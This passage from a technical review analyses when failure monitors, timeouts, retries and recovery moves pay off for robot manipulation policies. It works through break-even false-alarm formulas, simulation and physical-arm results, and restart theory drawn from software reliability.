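- Δ is the direct cost of a false alarm. It equals 1 + c(tfa − Ts), where the 1 is the reset, tfa is the average step of a false alarm, and Ts is the average step at which the interrupted attempts would have succeeded.
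- Cnever is the average cost of getting the task done from a fresh start without a monitor, including any failed attempts and resets along the way.

Of all attempts, a share p × d are failures that the monitor stops, and each saves c(Tf − td). A share (1 − p) × f are good attempts that it stops, and each costs Δ + Cnever. The monitor breaks even when the two totals are equal:

p × d × c(Tf − td) = (1 − p) × f × (Δ + Cnever)

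Solving for f gives the break-even rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c(Tf − td) / (Δ + Cnever)

For OpenVLA-OFT, p was 0.1372 and d was 0.879. The median success took 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, or about 0.00103. Every failure ran to the limit of 220 steps, and the alarm came at step 133 on average, which saved 87 steps, or 0.0897 resets. False alarms came at step 61.9 on attempts that would have succeeded at step 116, so Δ is 1 − 0.00103 × 54.1, or 0.944. Cnever was 0.297. Putting these together:

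f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Using the monitor adds 0.0835 resets per completed task, calculated as (f − f*) × (Δ + Cnever) / (1 − f). Without the monitor, a completed task takes 0.297 resets, so this is a 28% increase.

This monitor doesn't look bad by ordinary standards. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the paper that introduced VLA-TuG, use Bayes' rule to work out how often an alarm is correct:

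P(failure | alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

With the figures above, 66% of the monitor's alarms are correct, but 93% would have to be correct to break even at these prices. For VLA-TuG, on other simulated tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee a minimum of only 58% to 71% correct alarms, depending on the chosen false-alarm limit. The true share may be higher, but an operator with expensive resets could not count on it.

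The same monitor becomes less useful as the policy improves, because the factor p / (1 − p) falls from 0.159 when 13.7% of attempts fail to 0.01 when 1% do. All else being equal, a better policy therefore needs a much more precise monitor.

### What the simulations found

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested the policies OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. They ran 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular points, then restored those states and continued from them in different ways, producing 128,340 branches. The main comparison used 481 LIBERO-Plus task variants for each policy. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times and π0.5 failed 55 times.

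They first considered a perfect detector, which catches every failure at step zero (d = 1 and td = 0). It would lose money if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT or 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms happen. Most of the monitors in the previous section were set to allow 5% false alarms or more, so they would lose money at these prices even if they detected every failure instantly.

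None of the real monitors cost less than never intervening on these two policies:

| Monitor | Policy | False-alarm rate | Added cost per completed task (resets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps since progress | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.25% | 0.0835 |
| Jerkiness of commands | OpenVLA-OFT | not given | 0.0563 |
| Jerkiness of commands | π0.5 | not given | 0.0698 |
| Internal features | OpenVLA-OFT | 26.5% | 0.4988 |
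| Disagreement among sampled actions | π0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0235 |

The three monitors failed for different reasons. The one that counted steps since the last progress raised alarms too late to save much time. The internal-features detector, which the researchers modelled on *SAFE*, ranked attempts well, but its threshold transferred poorly to new tasks, where its false-alarm rate was 26.5% instead of the 5% target. The disagreement monitor's false-alarm rate would have been low enough if it had otherwise detected failures perfectly, but it did not.

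The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost rather than to hit 5%. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, this threshold produced no alarms on the test attempts, which is equivalent to switching the monitor off.

A plain timer did nearly as well as never intervening. The best timer on the validation data stopped every OpenVLA-OFT attempt still running at step 168. It added only 0.0038 resets per task, with a 95% interval from −0.0085 to 0.0348. It works because few successes last that long, but it saves only 52 steps on each failure. By the same formula, it becomes a net loss once more than about 0.7% of successes need longer than 168 steps.

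A monitor did help when failures were common. The researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, and the internal-features detector then did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving, 0.0431 resets per task, came in the evaluation where 34% of attempts failed. The 95% interval is narrow (0.0426 to 0.0432), but each evaluation of this detector held out only three underlying tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

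However, stopping early did not always reduce resets, even when the policy failed often. On a still weaker version of the policy, the counter of steps since progress had a false-alarm rate of 9.68% and added 0.2613 resets per task. A detector that caught every failure could have had the same false-alarm rate without adding resets.

The study applied five common measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the results favoured the monitor in 61 of 75 cases. But the cost comparison with never intervening favoured the monitor in none of the 15 combinations. Many of these cases share data, so the counts describe the disagreement but do not measure its statistical strength.

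### The recoverability horizon

Restarting abandons the current attempt. If the robot can rescue that attempt instead, the tradeoff between stopping too early and carrying on too long changes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore measured how long a rescue remains possible. They define the recoverability horizon as the latest saved point from which at least one available response still has a good chance of completing the task in the time left. Their main criterion for a good chance is 50%.

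To find the horizon of a failed attempt, they returned to each saved point and tried both letting the policy continue and using a fixed recovery move. In the recovery move, the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it seems to be holding, pulls back, and returns control to the policy. They ran each response four times from each point with small random disturbances to the arm's motion, and 16 times where the result was close. They estimated the success rate cautiously, so it took three successes out of four, rather than two, to count as a 50% chance.

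With OpenVLA-OFT, continuing reached a 50% chance of success at some point in only 14 of the 66 failures, and the median horizon in those 14 was step 44 of 220. With the recovery move, 33 failures had such a point, and the median horizon was step 64. In 32 failures, neither response reached 50% at any saved point, even near the start.

In the 14 cases, the horizon typically came seven steps after the first grasp attempt and, where the robot later dropped the object, 34 steps before the drop. By the time a person could see that something had gone wrong, it was usually too late to rescue the attempt by continuing. The monitor's alarm at step 133 came far too late for most rescues. A restart works equally well from any state, so a late alarm only reduces the time it saves.

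The recovery move did not always help. For π0.5, each response on its own could rescue 25 of the 55 failures. For one weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, continuing could rescue 50 of 51 failures and the recovery move only 43. The added noise had probably caused many of those failures, so a second run with different noise was often enough to rescue them.

The horizon also depends on the deadline. When the researchers gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance at each saved point instead of only the time remaining, the horizon typically moved 30 steps later, and 29 of the 55 failures changed category. A supervisor can make more attempts recoverable by extending the time limit, but failed attempts will then run longer.

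Comparing alarms with the horizon also requires a baseline. With OpenVLA-OFT, the horizon comes so early that about 73% of alarms at random times came after it. Most alarms from the real monitors also came after the horizon, but that alone is not strong evidence against them.

Responding to alarms with the recovery move instead of a restart cut the overhead added by the monitors by a factor of 3 to 13. A false alarm then interrupts a good attempt for 20 or 30 steps and may not ruin it. Even so, no monitor was clearly more efficient than never intervening on the two main policies.

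### Why a failure probability is not enough

Two studies of language-model agents, which carry out tasks in software, ran into the same problem. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compared agents with and without a second model that predicted failure and then either undid the last action or issued a warning. They count a recovery when a task fails without the intervention and succeeds with it, and a disruption when the reverse happens. Intervening raises the success rate only if

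failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

where the recovery rate is a share of the tasks that would have failed and the disruption rate is a share of those that would have succeeded. In a 50-task pilot in a simulated household, interventions recovered about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes, so the agent had to be failing at least 82% of the time for them to help. It was failing 89% of the time, and in the full test the success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points. On tasks where agents mostly succeeded, the interventions did nothing or did harm. One agent's success rate fell by 26 points, although the failure predictor had an AUROC of 94%.

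In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show why a more accurate probability would not solve this. They replayed agents to the same point and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points where the predicted chance of failure exceeded 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and no cutoff on this prediction could separate the two groups. When they trained the same kind of predictor on the same inputs to estimate how useful the handover would be, the average loss relative to the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

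For a robot, this suggests training a monitor on what a recovery move or restart achieves from each state, rather than on whether the attempt eventually failed. The branches in RESCUE provide this kind of data, but they come from a simulator. Collecting them on a physical robot would require returning the robot and its surroundings, such as a half-folded shirt or a moving conveyor, to exactly the same state 16 times, which isn't possible.

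### Scores that mostly measure how long an attempt lasted

Detection scores and costs disagree so much partly because of the effect of elapsed time, described in the previous section. In the simulations of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, a score that only counted planning steps had an AUROC of 100% on every split of the data. The counter of steps since progress had an AUROC of 97.9% over whole attempts, but only 63.7% over an early window.

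*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports the same effect in a separate set of 500 simulated attempts. A monitor that compares successive plans reached 100% over whole attempts but only 62.9% over the first five planning steps, which was not reliably better than chance. Only 14 attempts failed, so the test could easily have missed a moderately useful signal. The problem also affects the screening of training data. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), four scores perfectly separated good demonstrations from defective ones, but they dropped to between 44% and 76% once all recordings had the same length.

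Cutting attempts to a short common length removes the effect, but doesn't show how well the monitor works later in an attempt. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a method from survival analysis that compares, at each step, only the attempts still running, so all of them have lasted equally long. This matches how a monitor is used, because an alarm can only stop an attempt that has not finished. In a harder set of tasks with 51 failures, four of the five signals did no better than chance over the first seven planning steps. The fifth, which measured how much the policy's actions changed when the researchers reworded the instruction, reached only about 60% to 62%.

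Late in an attempt, only the slow successes are still running, and these may look more like failures. A monitor's score can therefore drop even though its signal has not changed. These slow successes are the right comparison for estimating the harm of a late false alarm, since they are the attempts it would interrupt.

### How expensive is a reset?

The conclusion against the monitors depends on the researchers' choice to weight one reset as heavily as ten typical successful runs. They also tried counting a successful run as anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. The counter of steps since progress produced a net loss at every weighting, although its loss with OpenVLA-OFT shrank from 0.0870 to 0.0551 resets per task.

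On at least one physical robot, a reset took much less time relative to a success than in the simulations. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) built a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and back, and they logged the time of every attempt and every request for help. When the robot requested a reset, the person took 8.8 seconds. The median successful placement took 23.8 seconds, and a failed attempt could run for 48 seconds. A success therefore took about as long as 2.7 resets, a ratio far outside the range in the simulations.

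Applying this ratio to the simulation figures for OpenVLA-OFT is an extrapolation that appears in neither paper, although the same arithmetic reproduces all four results that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues published for other ratios. At 2.7 resets per success, the break-even false-alarm rate rises from 1.01% to about 10%, so a monitor with 7.25% false alarms would become worth using. It would become worthwhile at about 1.3 resets per success, or when a reset takes less than roughly three quarters of the time of a typical success.

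This comparison values a second of the person's time the same as a second of the robot's. If the person's time is worth more than about twice as much, the monitor loses money again. The 8.8-second figure also comes from no more than three stops, with the person close by. Someone who has to cross a factory to reach the robot could easily take long enough that the monitor loses money. An operator can settle this by timing a few dozen resets, which is much easier than improving a detector.

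### When failures cost more than time

In the simulations, a failing robot only wastes time until the limit, but a real one may crush the carton, jam the conveyor or throw an object out of reach. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list the lack of simulated damage as a limitation of their study. This omission biases the result against monitors, because preventing damage is one of the main reasons to use them.

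Their formula extends easily to this case. Let h be the average damage per failure, measured in resets, and suppose that an alarm prevents all of it. Each correct alarm then saves c(Tf − td) + h. The cost of completing a task without a monitor also rises, because failures along the way now do damage, so Cnever increases by h × p / (1 − p). The new break-even rate is:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c(Tf − td) + h] / [Δ + Cnever + h × p / (1 − p)]

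The table applies it to the published figures for the counter of steps since progress, using the original weighting of ten successes per reset. The first row comes from the study, and the other rows are calculated from its figures.

| Average damage per failure (resets) | Break-even rate, OpenVLA-OFT | Break-even rate, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.5% |
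| 2 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 18.5% |

The actual false-alarm rates were 7.25% and 7.04%. The monitor becomes worth using for OpenVLA-OFT when h reaches about 0.60, and for π0.5 when h reaches about 1.4. The second threshold is higher mainly because the monitor caught only 52% of π0.5's failures.

These thresholds are low. Since h is an average over all failures, it reaches 0.6 if one failure in 50 does damage worth 30 resets and the others do none. In one of Telrandhe and Sharma's five sessions, the arm knocked the cube out of reach and the repair took 130 seconds, or about 15 resets. Averaged over the 21 failures in all five sessions, that event alone comes to 0.7 resets per failure. It is only one event, and an alarm might not have prevented it, but it suggests that zero damage is unusual.

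A more serious objection is that the alarm may come after the damage. The monitor stopped failing OpenVLA-OFT attempts at step 133 on average, and a robot that is going to drop something has often done so by then. If an alarm prevents only half of the damage, h has to reach about 1.3 rather than 0.6 to justify the monitor. If it prevents less than about 8%, no amount of damage justifies the monitor, because every false alarm leads to another attempt that may itself do damage. Detecting failures earlier is therefore much more valuable when failures cause damage than when they only waste time.

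The damage also varies with the kind of failure. A missed grasp usually does no harm, while pushing on a stuck drawer may bend the gripper. VLA-TuG tries to predict which of ten kinds of failure is coming, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest responding to the riskiest of its three most likely predictions. An operator could similarly set a low stopping threshold for damaging failures and a high one for minor ones. However, on a real robot doing unfamiliar tasks, the top prediction was only 8% more accurate than always naming the most common kind, so the predictions are not yet good enough for setting thresholds.

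### Reporting both errors separately

Putting everything into one currency works for cartons and technicians' time. It works badly for injuries, because few people would accept a design that allows one broken wrist per so many thousand resets saved. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose keeping two accounts. One scores how safe the situations after each decision are, and the other scores how much of its job the machine gets done. They then report three numbers, averaged over the situations that the machine is likely to meet:

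- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score that a machine with perfect perception would get minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the job score without the monitor minus the score with it.

The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored machine, so a report of the accidents a monitor prevents also shows how many remain. The simplest scoring counts every missed error as one unit of hazard and every false alarm as one unit of lost work. Safety gain divided by the share of errors is then the detection rate, and availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs is the false-alarm rate.

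More realistic scoring can reverse the impression. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a camera-based pedestrian detector. A monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detections appeared implausibly. Over 53 runs with smoke, glare and camera faults, they scored the monitor in two ways:

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
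|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside under the first scoring, but under the second it prevents only half of the collisions and the car loses 80% of its driving. The 80% figure is somewhat harsh because each run ended as soon as the car braked, whereas a real car could drive on after a false alarm. Even so, the first scoring is plainly the wrong one to show anyone deciding whether to use the monitor.

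False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected every site, the drone cut its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good site could therefore make the outcome worse, and in some cases the safety gain was negative. The same can happen with any robot that has no safe state to stop in.

The three numbers also suit robot arms. If each failure that runs on counts as one unit of hazard, and alarms are still assumed to come in time, the OpenVLA-OFT figures give 15.9 units of hazard per 100 completed tasks without the monitor and 2.1 with it. The safety gain is therefore 13.8, the residual hazard is 2.1, and the availability cost is 8.4 resets. Dividing 8.4 by 13.8 gives the 0.6 resets per failure at which the verdict changed, but an operator who has all three figures can value an avoided failure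 at a different number of resets, or decline to convert hazard into resets at all.

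## When restarting an attempt helps

The break-even false-alarm rate depends on the assumption that a new attempt has the same chance of success as any other, whatever went wrong before it. If the robot tends to fail again for the same reason, a restart is worth less than calculated. Computer engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because restarting is also the usual fix for a program that has stopped working.

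### Which faults a restart clears

The simplest automatic restart uses a watchdog timer, a countdown that a working program keeps resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer. This requires no diagnosis, but it detects only that the program has stopped running. A learned policy that keeps reaching for the same empty spot still produces its action chunks on time, so a watchdog would not restart it.

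Engineers also restart programs that have not failed yet. A program that runs for weeks accumulates leaked memory, unreleased file locks and rounding errors, and may eventually slow down or crash. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) describes stopping such a program and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. The best time to restart a server is when it is least busy.

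Whether a restart helps depends on the kind of fault. The computer scientist Jim Gray classified faults as deterministic or transient, and *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* fits faults caused by software ageing into his classification. A deterministic fault causes the same failure whenever the program gets the same input, so restarting doesn't help. A transient fault depends on passing conditions, such as which of two processes ran first, so the program will often succeed on the next try.

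Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), argued that hardware faults, bugs and operator mistakes will never disappear, so engineers should put more effort into recovering quickly. Faster recovery raises availability, and he noted that repair time is much easier to measure than the time between failures. Disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which hardly any customer could check, while even slow database recoveries took hours or days. Similarly, a robot operator can time 30 resets in an afternoon but may need weeks to show that the robot rarely fails.

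Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested which faults a restart clears by introducing 26 kinds of fault into an auction website (*Microreboot*, 2004). Restarting a few components of the program got the site working again for 19 of them, including deadlocks, infinite loops and some memory leaks, although in four of the 19 someone might still have to correct the database by hand. Most of the other seven required restarting the whole program or the operating system, but no restart could fix corrupted database tables, which needed repair.

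A typical component took about half a second to restart, compared with 19 seconds for the whole program. The recovery software therefore started with the smallest restart and moved to larger ones only if the fault remained. If restarting the operating system did not help either, it called a person. It also called a person when the same failure kept returning, because otherwise it might have restarted forever.

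These restarts were safe because the website kept its important data in separate stores that survived them. A robot's surroundings also survive a restart, but the fault is often in those surroundings. If the packing robot has knocked over a carton, the carton will still be on its side after the software restarts.

### The expected time to finish

Suppose an operator restarts every attempt that is still running after t seconds. The average time to a success then depends on these quantities:

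- T is the time that an attempt would take if nobody restarted it. It varies from one attempt to the next.
- F(t) is the probability that an attempt finishes within t seconds.
- c is the overhead of a restart, meaning the time needed to stop the robot, reset it and begin again.
- W is the expected total time until an attempt succeeds.

Each attempt runs until it finishes or reaches t, so it lasts E[min(T, t)] on average. With probability 1 − F(t) it does not finish in time. The robot then spends c on a restart and has the whole expected time W ahead of it again:

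W = E[min(T, t)] + (1 − F(t)) × (c + W)

Solving for W gives:

W = (E[min(T, t)] + (1 − F(t)) × c) / F(t)

*First Passage Under Restart* (Pal and Reuveni, 2016) gives the version without overhead, and *Constructing efficient strategies for the process optimization by restart* (Nikitin and Belan, 2023) adds the overhead, c. Nikitin and Belan also count this overhead for the first start, which makes every strategy slower by c and so doesn't affect which one is best.

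Suppose that 80% of attempts take 10 seconds and 20% take 120 seconds, perhaps because the gripper sometimes pushes an object into a corner and takes a long time to work it loose. Without restarts, the mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 120 = 32 seconds. If the operator restarts at 10 seconds, just after the quick attempts have finished, and each restart takes 5 seconds, the mean falls to (10 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.8 = 13.75 seconds. Restarting saves time as long as each restart takes less than 78 seconds.

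The choice of t matters a great deal, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Restart after | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 13.75 s |
| 20 s | 16.25 s |
| 60 s | 26.25 s |
| 83 s | 32 s |
| 119 s | 41 s |
| never | 32 s |

A timeout between 83 and 120 seconds is worse than none, because it discards slow attempts shortly before they would have finished. A timeout below 10 seconds is worse still, since no attempt would finish.

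Pal and Reuveni proved that no random restart schedule can beat the mean completion time of the best fixed restart time. The mean under a random schedule is a weighted average of the means for the fixed times it might pick, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. The result covers only rules that ignore what is happening during the attempt. A monitor that reads camera images or contact forces could do better than any timer, but an operator should compare it with the best timer rather than with no restarts.

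An operator can sometimes tell that restarting would help without knowing the whole distribution of T. If restarts are free and the standard deviation of T is larger than its mean, some restart rule reduces the mean. This is because an interruption at a random moment will probably land in a long attempt, since long attempts take up more of the robot's time than short ones. The average time left in that attempt is E[T²] / (2 × E[T]), which exceeds the mean of a new attempt exactly when the standard deviation exceeds the mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 44 seconds and the remaining time averages 46.25 seconds, compared with 32 for a new attempt.

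If each restart adds an overhead c, Nikitin and Belan's condition is that the remaining time must exceed the mean plus c. In the example, this holds for overheads up to 14.25 seconds, but restarting at the right moment helps for overheads up to 78 seconds, so failing the test doesn't show that restarts are useless. *Universal performance bounds of restart* (Starkov and Belan, 2022) adds a test that sometimes works when the first one fails: restarts with no overhead help if the mean is more than twice the median.

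### When the same scene fails again

All of these results assume that attempts are independent, so that earlier attempts don't affect how long a restarted one takes. This assumption may be badly wrong for a robot.

Suppose that the policy always solves 80% of scenes in 10 seconds and can never solve the other 20%, which a person clears after 120 seconds. The log of first attempts looks the same as before, with 80% of attempts ending at 10 seconds and 20% at 120. If the robot stops at 10 seconds and tries the same scene once more, the success rate stays at 80%, and the mean time per scene rises from 32 to 35 seconds because the extra try adds 15 seconds to every impossible scene. If the attempts were independent, the extra try would raise the success rate to 96%.

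Most robots probably fall between these extremes. Let μ be the average success rate over all scenes and V the variance of the success rate from scene to scene. If the scene stays the same after a failure, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

μ − V / (1 − μ)

Suppose three robots each succeed in 80% of first attempts, and each retries the scenes where it failed. If the first robot has an 80% success rate in every scene, V (the variance in success rate across scenes) is zero and a retry has an 80% chance of success. If the second has a 95% success rate in half the scenes and 65% in the other half, a retry has a 69% chance. If the third always succeeds in 80% of scenes and always fails in the rest, a retry has no chance. Because all three have the same first-attempt success rate, V cannot be estimated from one attempt per scene. Estimating it requires letting the robot try again in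 scenes where it has failed.

### What a restart resets

"Restarting" a robot can mean several different things, which clear different faults.

| Action | What it can clear | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the software | Hung programs, leaked memory | The arm's position and the scene |
| Clear the policy's memory and queued actions | Plans based on old images | The arm's position and the scene |
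| Home the arm (return it to a fixed starting pose) | Arm positions missing from the training data | The scene |
| Restore the scene | Dropped or displaced objects | Whatever made the original scene hard |

A restart, in the strict sense, begins from a reset scene, while a retry begins from the scene as the failed attempt left it. Reliability engineers need to track which one the robot has done, because the assumption that attempts are independent is more plausible for a restart, provided that the reset also varies the scene. If someone puts every object back exactly where it was, a policy that cannot solve that scene will fail again.

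Returning a robot to its home pose before each attempt can make a large difference. On the cube-moving arm that Telrandhe and Sharma built, the placing policy worked the first time they ran it by itself. When it alternated with the retrieving policy, it failed five times out of five, because each attempt began wherever the arm had stopped, whereas every demonstration had started from the home pose. Homing the arm between attempts, which takes about five seconds, solved the problem. Fox makes a similar point about software, where a program's start state is usually its best-tested state.

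Homing and checking the cube's position took about a quarter of the arm's time, whether or not attempts succeeded. A calculation that counts only the time the policy is running would therefore underestimate c.

### Retry rules on a physical arm

Telrandhe and Sharma also compared two rules for what the arm should do after a failure. The first was to keep trying as long as the cube was within reach. The second added asking a person for help after two failures in a row.

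| | No retry limit | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 30.9 min | 20.1 min |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Times a person stepped in | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The retry limit probably caused little of the difference, even though results were worse with it on every measure. Of the 10.4 seconds of human time per success, 7.1 went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule, 2.5 on setting up the sessions, and only 0.8 on stops caused by the limit. The gap in success rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The comparison can't establish which rule is better, because there were only five sessions and five of the six interventions under the retry limit happened in one of them.

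After the arm failed to place the cube, its next placing attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 20 out of 34 (59%) for its other placing attempts. There was no sign that one failure made another more likely, and without the limit the arm never failed more than twice in a row, so the limit had almost nothing to prevent. But 8 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 82%, so retries could still be considerably worse than other attempts.

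The way this arm fails may explain the result. Most failed placements ended early, with the cube landing beside the tray, so the next attempt began with the cube in a new position. In an earlier pilot session, however, the retrieving policy hovered one or two centimetres above the cube without grasping it, and did the same on the next attempt from the same state. Telrandhe and Sharma then retrained that policy with 25 extra demonstrations that started from failed states, and in the later sessions it succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts. Retries may work well on this arm partly because its builders had already addressed a failure that repeated.

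They also replayed the logs with a rule under which a person does a reset only if a fresh start would raise the chance of success enough, compared with a retry, to justify the person's time. If a success is worth 50 seconds of robot time, and a second of the person's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's, an 8.8-second reset has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. The estimated improvement was negative at all ten decision points, so the rule never called for a reset. Nobody has yet run the rule on the arm.

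### Stalls that persist

Retries look much less promising when the robot has stopped making progress and nothing in the scene is changing. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CoachSI*, using simulated kitchens where a robot had to complete several subtasks in sequence, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. They counted an attempt as stalled when it had completed no new subtask for 320 control steps. They saved 500 stalled states from the failed attempts of two policies and had the same policy continue from each one six times. In 97% of these continuations, it made no further progress in another 320 control steps.

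The policies generally had the skills they needed, succeeding in 79% and 86% of attempts at single-step tasks. When Tao and colleagues replaced the overall instruction with the correct next step, the policies completed that step 4.6 times as often. Rewording the original instruction had no clear effect, and six tries from the same state with the same instruction were nearly always useless. These results suggest that a retry should change something relevant to the failure.

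However, the improvement was only 10.5 percentage points, so even with the right instruction the robot remained stuck about 87% of the time. When a vision-language model gave such instructions throughout every attempt, choosing each step from camera images, the main policy completed 28.7% of the attempts that it failed on its own. But its overall success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%, so the instructions must have caused many attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

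The 97% figure probably overstates how often a stall during a live attempt is permanent. All 500 states came from attempts that eventually failed, so the sample leaves out robots that paused and then finished the task. The experiment also tested continuing from the stall rather than restarting from a clean scene, which might have worked much better. The experiment supports ending a stalled attempt sooner, but it doesn't show what to do next.

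### What rewinding loses

A restart can also throw away useful progress. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) measured this loss with ten policies in a simulator by changing what the robot saw while it was moving, using changes such as a shifted camera, sensor noise, different lighting and distracting objects. In one version of each run, the robot carried on, and in another, the arm and the policy's memory were reset to their state at the start of the instruction while the change stayed in place.

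Carrying on worked better than rewinding for all ten policies, by 3.0 to 20.4 percentage points. A robot that is already halfway to an object has less left to do with a poor view. Rewinding also used up time, typically leaving robots with 28 to 66 fewer of their 360 allowed steps. This accounted for most of their shortfall compared with robots that had faced the change from the start.

Even discarding queued actions can reduce performance. The X-VLA policy executes 20 planned actions before it takes in a new image of the scene. Its advantage over rewinding was 6.2 points, and clearing only its queue in the simulator removed 4.7 of them, because this replaced a plan made from a clear image with one made from a corrupted image.

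These attempts had not failed when the change occurred, so the experiment is better evidence about false alarms than about restarting after a failure. For example, a change in lighting could set off a monitor that responds to unfamiliar images, and restarting would then make success less likely.

Pakdamansavoji did not test rewinding after an object had moved, but earlier progress seems to matter less then. The policies did about equally well whether the object moved before the instruction began or during the motion. The gripper passed through the target's old position in only 27 of 150 failures after the target had moved, so old plans were not the main problem, and clearing the policy's memory would probably not have prevented most of these failures.

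### Setting a timeout and a retry limit from logs

An operator can choose a timeout from the robot's own records as follows:

1. Log when each attempt started and ended, whether it succeeded, how many failures on the same scene came before it, and what the robot or a person reset beforehand. Record the robot's time and the person's time for every reset.
2. Run some attempts with a generous time limit. If every attempt stops at 30 seconds, the log can't show how many would have finished at 40.
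3. For each possible timeout t, calculate the share of attempts that finished by then, F(t), and the average of min(T, t). Put these into the formula with the measured overhead, and choose the timeout that gives the lowest W.
4. Check that timeout on attempts that played no part in choosing it.

*Efficiency of a Stochastic Search with Punctual and Costly Restarts* (Husain and Krishna, 2018) shows that if completion times have a single peak, the best timeout is longer than the most common completion time. Overhead makes the best timeout longer still, because a longer timeout means fewer restarts. Nikitin and Belan also give a range of timeouts that is certain to help if attempts are independent. It runs from the median completion time to half the difference between the mean completion time and the overhead. In the example with 10-second and 120-second attempts and a 5-second overhead, the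 range is 10 to 13.5 seconds. If the range is empty, a good timeout may still exist, but the operator needs the full formula to find it.

The retry limit needs different data, namely the success rate after one failure on a scene, after two, and so on. Let s be the chance that the next retry succeeds, r its average cost, and H the cost of calling a person, including whatever the robot still has to do afterwards. A successful retry avoids the call, so retrying is worthwhile as long as:

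s × H > r

Suppose that a policy can never solve 10% of scenes and succeeds in eight out of nine attempts on the rest, so 80% of first attempts succeed. After one failure, the scene is equally likely to be impossible or solvable, and a retry has a 44% chance of success. After two failures, the chance is only 9%. If a retry takes 15 seconds and calling someone takes 60, the break-even chance is 25%, so the robot should retry once and then call. If failed attempts sometimes break things or knock objects out of reach, r should include the average loss from that damage, which may rule out even the first retry.

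Estimating s takes more data than a short trial provides. Distinguishing a 40% success rate on retries from a 60% rate on other attempts takes about 95 attempts of each kind, at 5% significance and 80% power. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm made 13 such retries in 51 minutes, so it would need about six hours to make 95. The operator should also choose at random between a retry and a full reset after some failures, because resetting only the scenes that look hopeless would make retries look more successful than they are.

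## Recovery moves and handing control to another policy or a person

Recovery moves and handovers are meant to save an attempt while it is still running. The robot can back away and approach the object again, or a stronger policy or a person can take control. A restart throws away whatever the robot has already achieved, and a retry begins only after an attempt has ended.

### Retracing the arm's path

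Backtrack, the recovery method from *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, starts from the idea that a robot usually can't put a displaced object back but can always move its own arm. It works as follows:

1. Each time the VLA plans an action chunk, a small extra network, the failure head, reads the VLA's internal features and estimates the probability that the attempt will fail. The developers trained it on 8,000 to 20,000 simulated attempts per policy, labelling every frame with the outcome of its attempt.
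2. If the probability exceeds a threshold (0.90 to 0.99, depending on the policy), the controller pauses the policy.
3. The arm retraces its recent motion in reverse. For π0.5, it goes back a fixed 50 steps. For the other two policies, it continues until the predicted probability of failure is low again, within a minimum and maximum distance.
4. The unchanged policy resumes. During a cooldown of 50 steps, no new retreat can start, so the controller doesn't immediately react to the state it has just left.
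5. After three retreats, the retreat cap, the policy runs without help until the time limit.

The controller reverses the arm's actual motion, not the motion the policy commanded. If the policy commands the arm to move down five centimetres and the table stops it after three, reversing the command would leave the arm two centimetres too high. In the main tests, the controller also reverses the gripper's commands, so retreating past a grasp opens the gripper again.

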